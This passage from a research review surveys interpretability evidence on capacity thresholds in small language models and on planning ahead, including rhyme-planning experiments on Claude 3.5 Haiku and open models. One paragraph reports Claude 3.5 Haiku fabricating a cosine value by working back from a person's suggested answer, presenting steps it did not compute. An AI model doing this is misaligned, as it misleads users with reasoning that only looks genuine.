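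Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, below which no seed succeeded on the addition task. Successes first appeared at three layers when they varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They call this the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A series with one run per size can therefore greatly overestimate the minimum size needed to learn a task.

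Hundreds of full training runs are too expensive for large language models, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training from 80 seeds. The text was a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing, or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached that level with 10%.

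The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, a fairly simple skill. The runs also shared most of their pretrained parameters, so they were less independent than runs trained from scratch. Still, models learned the skill reliably at one size but only by chance at a smaller one, and adding relevant training text made the smaller models learn it reliably too. Priority and chance both seem to play a part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for room in a small model and that the seed influences which ones it learns.

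Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of variation in language models trained from scratch. They used ten independent training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested whether the model could complete a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. This may still be consistent with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that size had no detectable effect on when induction heads begin to form, because completing a long sequence takes more than the first traces of an induction head. Baherwani and colleagues also found that even smaller models learned a simpler task early in training, which was to finish a word they had seen once before.

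To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after a run acquired a skill. They made the earlier checkpoint use the later one's attention patterns in the 16 most influential heads, changing nothing else, and this recovered most of the later performance. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining work and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They suspect that training searches for a useful pattern in each head more or less separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. In their artificial tasks, adding heads of a given dimension consistently lowered the final loss. The language-model tests cover elementary skills in models below a billion parameters, and whether luck matters as much for more complex mechanisms remains unknown.

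### Scores and series that make growth look sudden

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring. But by their estimate, which Zhao and colleagues cite, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, remained emergent. Later replies have used smoother measures. Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the token losses, and still found the two clusters. In the Qwen experiment, the loss also separated groups of weak models whose accuracy was near zero. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Most of those checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, or roughly two billion tokens, so the jump was quick relative to the whole run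 but may not have been instantaneous.

Smoother measures do not help when the series has too few sizes. Zhao and colleagues use a standard index of suddenness, called breakthroughness, which divides the total rise in a score by the typical step between neighbouring sizes:

$$B = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score at the $i$-th size, and the sign is positive when the score rises. Suppose five models score 0, 2, 4, 96 and 98. Three of the four steps are 2 points, so $B$ is 49, which indicates a very sudden rise. If two more models with sizes between the third and fourth score 35 and 65, the steps become 2, 2, 31, 30, 31 and 2, and $B$ falls to 4.6. Perfectly even growth over the original five sizes would give 4. The mechanism is the same, but $B$ fell because more sizes were measured.

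### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different outcome when researchers change one thing about a small model that seems to lack a mechanism.

| Experiment | Depth | Priority | Chance | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the model, same layers | Still absent | Appears once there is room | Appears in more runs | Already there, grows stronger |
| Train again with new seeds | Absent every time | Absent in nearly every run | Present in some runs | Weakly present in every run |
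| Add text that calls for the mechanism | Still absent | Appears at a smaller size | Appears in more runs | Already there, grows stronger |
| Use a smoother score or more sizes | Step remains | Step remains | Two clusters remain | Step becomes a slope |

More than one explanation can hold at once. In the addition task, a minimum capacity and random variation between seeds both played a part. Researchers who report a threshold have seldom run all four experiments, and the common practice of comparing finished models from one family is not one of the four.

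### Thresholds reported for concepts, binding and truth

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) makes the sharpest claim about a series of models of different sizes. It compares ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that resembles a transcoder but reproduces the activations it receives, on the largest model's activations for about 26,000 exam questions. Another language model labelled the autoencoder's units with concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications", and the researchers kept the units whose labels passed a check. In the models below 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% of these concepts became active. At 410 million parameters about 95% did, and the figure stayed high in all the larger models. The jump came at the same point for most subjects, though business concepts became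 stable only above one billion parameters.

To apply the autoencoder to a smaller model, Sawmya and colleagues rotated that model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. They checked that the rotation preserved the geometry of the smaller model's activations, but any rotation does this, so the check does not rule out that a small model represents "Newton's laws" along a different direction, which the autoencoder would miss. The autoencoder also allowed only one unit to be active per question, so it would not register a concept with a weak response.

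The measure also swung widely within a single training run, which is another reason for caution. In the 12-billion model, the share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between updates 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. It seems unlikely that the model lost and regained that many concepts. The difference in depth complicates the comparison further, because the 410-million model has 24 layers and the 160-million model has only 12. Later experiments by Baherwani and colleagues on the same family do not support a general change between those two sizes, since all ten of their 160-million runs learned to complete repeated sequences, though that skill is much simpler than a concept from physics. A better test would be to train an autoencoder on the 160-million model's own activations and look for the concepts there.

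Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to whom. Given that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, it must answer "Bangkok" for Bob. They found that the model adds a shared code to the activations of each pair, so that "France" is represented as

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

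where $f(a)$ stands for the country and $b(k)$ is the code for the $k$-th pair. "Alice" carries a matching code. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 99% or higher without intervention. When the researchers exchanged the codes of the two countries, it fell to 3% or less, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the codes of both the people and the countries brought it back to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism in that model.

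The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Feng and Steinhardt repeated the interventions across the Pythia and LLaMA families, leaving out the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model because of its cost. They report the codes in "every sufficiently large model" and find that the interventions were more effective in larger models, which seems more like gradual strengthening than a sudden arrival. The task also requires the model to recall capital cities, so if a small model can't do that, the test can't show whether it has the codes. Models can also bind without the codes. In a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model attached each option directly to its label.

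*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks, found that models combine three ways of finding a bound item. One uses the item's place in the list, which works well at the beginning and end of a text but poorly in the middle. The others use the item it belongs with and a direct pointer to the item itself. This does not settle whether models under 2 billion parameters bind in the same way. But a small model without clear binding codes might still use one of the other routes, so a search for the codes alone could miss a counterpart to the larger models' mechanism.

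In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They compared LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", plotting the activations along their directions of greatest variation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sentences comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true sentences separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along a common direction. They conclude that larger models represent a more abstract notion of truth, and support this with interventions that made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

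Three model sizes are too few to show how abrupt the change is, particularly with a fivefold gap between the last two. The plots are also weak evidence that a truth direction is absent, because they show only the directions with the most variation. The 7-billion-parameter model could have a truth direction that varies too little to be visible. Marks and Tegmark explain the opposed directions in this way, suggesting that a model may represent both truth and something like close association between words, and that the plot shows whichever varies more. The 13-billion-parameter model also went through a similar progression from layer to layer. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in its early layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and along the same direction in later layers. The general representation therefore already existed in that model for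 some kinds of sentence.

Researchers still dispute how general truth directions are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines this question and cites earlier work that found them sensitive to context. If the direction shifts with context even in large models, then models with 7 and 70 billion parameters differ only in degree, in how many kinds of sentence share a direction.

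## What counts as planning ahead, and the rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Planning ahead, the second candidate, is harder to define than induction heads. Several studies between 2023 and 2025 trained probes or similar tools to read later tokens, or the topic of the next paragraph, from a model's activations, and some of them called it planning when this worked. Probes also pick up information that a model never uses, so Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation causes.

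### Forward and backward planning

Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and has an internal representation of some later word or concept $t$. Hanna and Ameisen say that the model plans if this representation meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that it causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k$ is greater than 1. The second, backward planning, is that it causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

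Their standard example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a good model continues with "an accountant". A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" meets the first condition if it causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later. It meets the second if it also causes the model to write "an" instead of "a". Requiring $k > 1$ excludes the next token, which every language model has to predict anyway.

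The forward condition rules out the model that prints only 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, as well as one that prints a single token forever. A probe could predict later tokens in either model, but removing whatever the probe reads should have no effect.

The backward condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas" a model may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, so the forward condition holds. But the backward condition fails, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. The model has looked up a fact early and kept it until needed, which doesn't require reasoning back from a goal. The backward condition alone would also be too loose, since a representation of a gloomy mood can shape every word in a line of verse without determining the last word.

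Even if it doesn't meet this strict definition, a model that retrieves "Austin" early is still doing work for a later token. Before anyone had causal evidence of planning, researchers had begun to measure how much of this work language models do.

### Preparing for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations for why activations at one position help the model at later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current position that is of no use there, because it will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

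The two explanations differ in the training signal they need. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. Training adjusts the parameters along

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the computation at position $i$ for helping at a later position, and only these terms can teach a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained a model without them, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it performed.

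They first built a task that demands preparation. The model reads a sequence of random numbers $x_n$. At each position it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability $p$ it must instead output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network. An ordinary two-layer transformer instead learned the easier method of computing one sine per position and adding them up later. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, before it was useful, and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. Its loss, scaled by $p$, was below 0.1 in every setting, compared with roughly 1 to 1.3 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. This held even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. By the rule of thumb for parameter counts, the network had about 400,000 parameters.

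The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million text sequences of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | What earlier positions contribute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations trained to help both now and later | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Activations trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Present-only | Activations from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
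| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that, losing only 0.12. The present-only model can be optimized solely for the next token because it uses the ordinary model's computations from earlier positions, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. So preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model very little worse at predicting the next one. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what looks like preparation.

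Wu and colleagues then compared eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened gradually with size, and they conclude that larger models prepare for the future in a way that small ones cannot. However, ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch, so all eight runs continued from Pythia models that were already trained. The largest model also took eight times as many updates as the smallest, because its batches were smaller. Myopic training removes the reward for pre-caching, and more updates give a model more opportunity to stop doing it, which may explain some of the trend.

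A myopia gap also does not show what a model prepares. It would widen if large models looked up more facts early, as in the Austin example, without choosing any later word. It is therefore evidence about forward preparation but not about backward planning.

### A couplet about a rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first causal evidence of both kinds of planning in a language model. The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

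The transcoder circuit for this rhyme ran through the line break, where the model had not yet written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and then choosing a final word that both rhymed with "grab it" and suited a hungry animal. In that case, rhyme features and meaning features would have combined just before "rabbit".

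Such a circuit describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers intervened in the model itself. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. The probabilities for the final word changed accordingly. One injected feature, for "green", came from a separate poem. It responds to the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings, so the model seems to use the same features to plan a word as to read it.

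They also repeated the intervention at different token positions, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", injecting "green" and recording the probability of the final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. This is strong evidence against improvisation, because if the "green" feature worked simply by raising the score of "green" as the next token, it should have worked best immediately before the final word, where it did nothing. The line break is therefore the planning site for this couplet, the position where the model holds the plan and from which the plan affects the output.

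*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates three claims in this result: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, because the single position could be the one right before the rhyme, as it nearly always was in Jacopin's tests on open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The second and third claims make the Claude result evidence of planning, but the position sweep behind the second used only one poem.

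### Writing towards the planned word

The results so far show forward planning. Backward planning also requires the "rabbit" features at the line break to affect the words between the line break and the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit for "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features were active in this circuit and increased the activity of a group of features that typically come before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

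The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, drawing 500 samples per experiment, and the sentence structure changed to lead up to the new final word. To test this beyond one couplet, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. In one example, the first line ended in "light" and the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described a path lit for a lone white rabbit. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme that the prompt asked for.

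The 70% measures only forward planning, because it counts final words and not whether the line prepares for them. In the sample lines, the meadow leads naturally to "green", but a poem about a chatbot has it trying to be "helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the words leading up to the new ending fit it. An injected feature could also turn the whole line towards a topic, such as meadows, without the model working back from a final word. The change at "like" is better evidence that the model works backwards, because "like a" has no special connection with rabbits but makes sense as a step towards a comparison.

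The figure also does not show how often the model plans without intervention. Injecting a feature shows that the later computation responds to a plan at the line break, but the researchers supplied that plan. When they looked for the model's own plans, they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Planning could be the normal way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets if the first explanation is right, whereas under the second the model improvises some of them. The published experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

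The cases are also a selected set. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their examples as existence proofs from a biased sample. Jacopin points out that they don't document steering strength, and each injection uses a feature that someone picked. When Jacopin changed the injected feature in one small model, the relative effect rose from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold, although the target word remained improbable. These limits don't cast doubt on the result for the couplet itself, where the evidence from the circuit, suppression, injection and position all agrees.

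A second case in the same study also meets the backward condition. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5. The model could not calculate the cosine, but the prompt said that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the circuit showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps consistently led to those instead. The model did not have to choose the goal, which was in the prompt, but it did work back from that goal to the text that leads there.

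### What one model can show about scale

Lindsey and colleagues establish that planning exists in one model, but they test none of the four conditions for a new mechanism. Showing a threshold would require finding that models below some size don't plan, and they report no test of planning in a smaller model. They did compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, but on how many features each shares between languages. Their study therefore shows only that a model of Claude 3.5 Haiku's size is large enough to plan, and Anthropic has not published its number of parameters. Jacopin describes it as two to three orders of magnitude larger than models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, which can only be an estimate.

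Studying a single model also cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary pretraining may give models little incentive to plan. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text that already exists. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and gives "a" too high a probability, the training text supplies "an" regardless, and the model continues from the correct text. The failure slightly increases the loss on one token. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. Commercial assistants usually get some training of this kind after pretraining. If a small pretrained model does not plan and Claude 3.5 Haiku does, the cause could be either size or training.

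### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess lets researchers examine training pressure in a small model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines the network with an explicit search through possible moves, but they examined the network alone, which reads a position and gives a probability to each legal move in one pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens.

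They wanted positions in which simple rules of thumb fail. From 900,000 online puzzles they removed those that a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then mates by moving the rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

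To test this by activation patching, they made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the best move but had little effect on the weak network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

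One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, and the network appears to use them to work out what that piece would do after moving. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

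Several kinds of causal evidence support look-ahead in the chess network, but they concern hard puzzles that the network solves, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from one position to another. The mechanism can also be present when the answer is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on a different group of puzzles and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

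Leela's look-ahead resembles backward planning more than forward planning, because a later move shapes the present one, as "rabbit" shaped "like". But the network produces one move and then starts over from the next board, so it doesn't need to store the third move until it plays it. A language model can reuse the activations at a line break while it writes the line.

The comparison with Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 model is still useful because the two networks are nearly the same size. The GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and was trained on general text, prepared very little for later tokens. The 109-million-parameter network looked ahead, but it was trained to reproduce the results of an earlier engine's search, where a good move often depends on what comes two moves later. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference between models trained on artificial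 tasks. On text from a formal grammar, the activations held information mainly about the next few tokens, while on a task that rewards working backwards from the end, they held information about tokens much further on. These measurements do not show that the models used the information.

A network far smaller than any of the Qwen-3 models can therefore learn to look ahead if its training rewards it enough, so look-ahead has no general minimum size. This fits the explanation that models learn rarely useful skills last, since Leela has only chess to learn, while a language model of the same size must divide its parameters among everything that text contains. Leela does not show that small language models plan. Its mechanism works on squares and piece moves, and it would count as a small-model counterpart to Claude's rhyme planning only if a smaller language model were found to represent a later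 word in a similar way and write towards it.

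## Whether smaller models plan ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" at the line break and then wrote towards it. A smaller model might do only part of this, such as representing the rhyming sound without choosing a particular word, or choosing a word without preparing the line for it. A yes-or-no test of planning would miss these partial cases, which are what a counterpart of this mechanism in a smaller model would look like.

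### A ladder of counterparts

For rhyming couplets, five findings would each suggest that a smaller model is more like Haiku, and they can be roughly ordered by how close a similarity they suggest. A model that improvises, picking the rhyming word only when it has to write it, could also produce some of these findings, so each one needs to be checked against that possibility.

| Rung | What researchers would have to find | How an improvising model could reach it |
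|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe recovers the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line | The last word of the first line already fixes the rhyme |
| Steerable | Changing those activations changes the last word of the second line | It looks back at them only when it reaches the rhyme |
| Changed path | The words in between change too | Any disturbance can change the next few words |
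| Supporting path | The changed words make the new rhyme likelier | The change shifts the topic, and some rhyming words suit the new topic |
| Same site | The model holds the plan at the line break, as Haiku does | It copies the sound there but uses it only at the end |

"Steerable" corresponds to forward planning and "supporting path" to backward planning. The rungs do not depend strictly on one another. For example, a model could prepare its line well while holding the plan on the last word of the first line. It would then plan as Haiku does, but from a different site. The ladder also does not specify what the plan contains, which might be a sound such as "-ight" or a word such as "night".

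Four studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence on planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen traced transcoder circuits in five Qwen-3 models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen-3 family, two generations of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching on 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Jacopin focused on four small models. The "27B" in a name such as Gemma-3-27B means the model has 27 billion parameters.

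### Planning one word ahead

The shortest form of planning is choosing the next word to fit the one after it. Hanna and Ameisen's first task extends the "an accountant" example to 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. All five models got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. When the answer was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right.

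Their second task used sums. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the next word is "1". The 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance and the 8-billion-parameter model was perfect, so the threshold came at a smaller size than for "an". The small models could do the arithmetic but had no way to use the coming number to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the correct number, including after the wrong verb, which produced "there are 1 dog".

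Models of every size did worse on a Spanish version of the task, which used "el" and "la" in place of "a" and "an". No model recognised more than about 60% of the nouns that need "la", and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen-3 may simply be weak in Spanish.

In the English tasks, circuits for the larger models contained features at the word "is" that represented the planned word. These raised the activity of features that make the model say "an". To test this, the researchers ablated the planned-word features where a model had been right and multiplied their activity by five where it had been wrong. Ablation hurt performance on "an" and amplification greatly improved it, while amplifying random features did not help. Both changes had almost no effect on performance on "a", which the models write by default.

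Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, without any reasoning back from the word. When they repeated the test with all other features held fixed, the effect shrank and amplification hurt as often as it helped, which means the planned word works largely through the intermediate "say an" features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

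Amplifying the planned word also corrected failures in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the link from the word to the article already existed there. Hanna and Ameisen counted the active planning features on the "an" examples. These two mid-sized models had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they failed. The largest model had many whether it answered correctly or not, and the two smallest seldom had any. The mid-sized models therefore have a partly formed version of the same circuit, which fails at least in part because the planned word is not active enough. The circuit's rise in strength from 4 to 14 billion parameters is hard to describe as abrupt.

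Training also affected the results. Hanna and Ameisen mostly studied instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests. The base versions, without that training, were slightly better at "a" and "an" but much worse at "is" and "are". They attribute the difference to the training data, because the article task resembles ordinary text, while the "is" and "are" task uses sums like the mathematics common in instruction tuning. In a small test in Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, planning did increase with model size. Chinese nouns need particular measure words before them, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases at the low end of the size range and 52% at the high end.

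Maar and colleagues found a similar link in much smaller models. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" or "whale", then steered the models at the end of the question towards the other noun of a pair. In all 23 models, the shares of "a" and "an" shifted to match the new noun before the model had written it.

This seems to conflict with the Qwen-3 result, where the smallest models always wrote "a", but the prompts may explain part of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen put one randomly chosen example before each description, and about three-quarters of the examples in their data use "a". Maar and colleagues used two fixed examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and selected questions that smaller models could answer. A small model that tends to repeat the article it has just seen would do badly on Hanna and Ameisen's prompts but not necessarily on Maar and colleagues'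 prompts. Maar and colleagues also measured a change in frequency, which can reveal a weak link even if the model still writes "a" most of the time.

Researchers used sums to test whether steering changed the answer Gemma-3-27B had planned. On one prompt whose answer was 3, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried the answer as well as the verb, although steering changed the answer only occasionally across the whole test set.

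Short plans also occur in code written by a model with about 2 billion parameters. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later token and suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token and changed at least one token between the two. In one problem, the program had to form the largest number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits", and the model then sorted the list. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote "max" instead, never sorted the list and produced a program that failed its tests. In other problems, and sometimes at neighbouring tokens of the same program, the model improvised rather than planned.

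### Reading the rhyme from the activations

Couplets require the model to look several words further ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. One set of probes used the activations at the line break, and another used those at the first word after it. If a model builds a plan at the line break, the first set should predict the word more accurately.

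The advantage of the line break grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Probes on ordinary text showed no such pattern. They did no better than guessing from word frequency when predicting eight tokens ahead, about the distance to the rhyme.

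A common weakness of probes is that they can predict a model's output from activations that have little effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated this by asking models to add a sentence to a story that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched.

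### Steering the last word

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families and 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they took the difference between the average activations of 85 lines of each kind, multiplied it by 1.5 and added the resulting vector to the activations of a new first line at the same position and layer. They let the model write the second line and counted how often it ended in "-ight". When they added the vector at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Only the models worst at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma-3-1B, did so much less often.

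Ma and Rui used activation patching to test the same position. They paired prompts whose first lines ended in words such as "fright" and "fear" and measured how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme. Patching all layers at once gave the following rates.

| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | New rhyme, patching the last word | New rhyme, patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
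| Qwen-3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76% | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85% | 1, 0, 0, 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75% | 2, 0, 0, 2% |

Each rate comes from 100 samples on only five pairs of prompts, but at the last word the rate rises steadily with model size in the Qwen-3 series. Model family also matters, since the smallest Llama-3 model did slightly better than the Qwen-3 model with eight times as many parameters. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3, so the size thresholds they found may be higher than those of other families.

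Success at the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning, however, because any model that rhymes must use that word, and an improvising model could look back at it just before writing the rhyme. The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen-3 models works much like this. Towards the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line end cause attention heads to look back at the end of the first line and copy features for the rhyming sound, which raise the scores of words with that sound. When the researchers amplified the line-end features three tokens into the second line, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too early. The rhyming sound is therefore available from the start of the second line, but these models seem to retrieve it only near the end.

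Such a plan is also less specific than Haiku's, because it sets a sound and not a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards particular words after a first line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both "light" and "night". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than they could get by steering towards whole families of rhymes. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge with size. Haiku would fit that pattern, since an injected word ended the line in 70% of the poems, but the evidence on the open models comes mainly from one prompt.

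### Whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues found that steering Gemma-2-9B towards a different rhyme also changed the words before the last one. After a first line ending in "wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the new earlier words favour the new rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. Without the first line, only the remaining words of the second can indicate the rhyme.

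In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, measured as the average frequency of the other families. For lines written under steering, the regenerated word belonged to the new family about as often as it had belonged to the original one without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan backwards, though more weakly than large ones.

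Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result with 985 first lines. They turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those of a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed up to 60% of the time. In these two models, but not in the two smallest, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

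The researchers then tested whether those changes helped the models produce the new rhyme. They removed the last word from each model's original and steered second lines, then had the model complete each line with the steering still on. The models produced the new rhyme equally often after either line, so the steered words did not seem to make it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen read this as a lack of strong backward planning, although the results for the larger models slightly favored backward planning.

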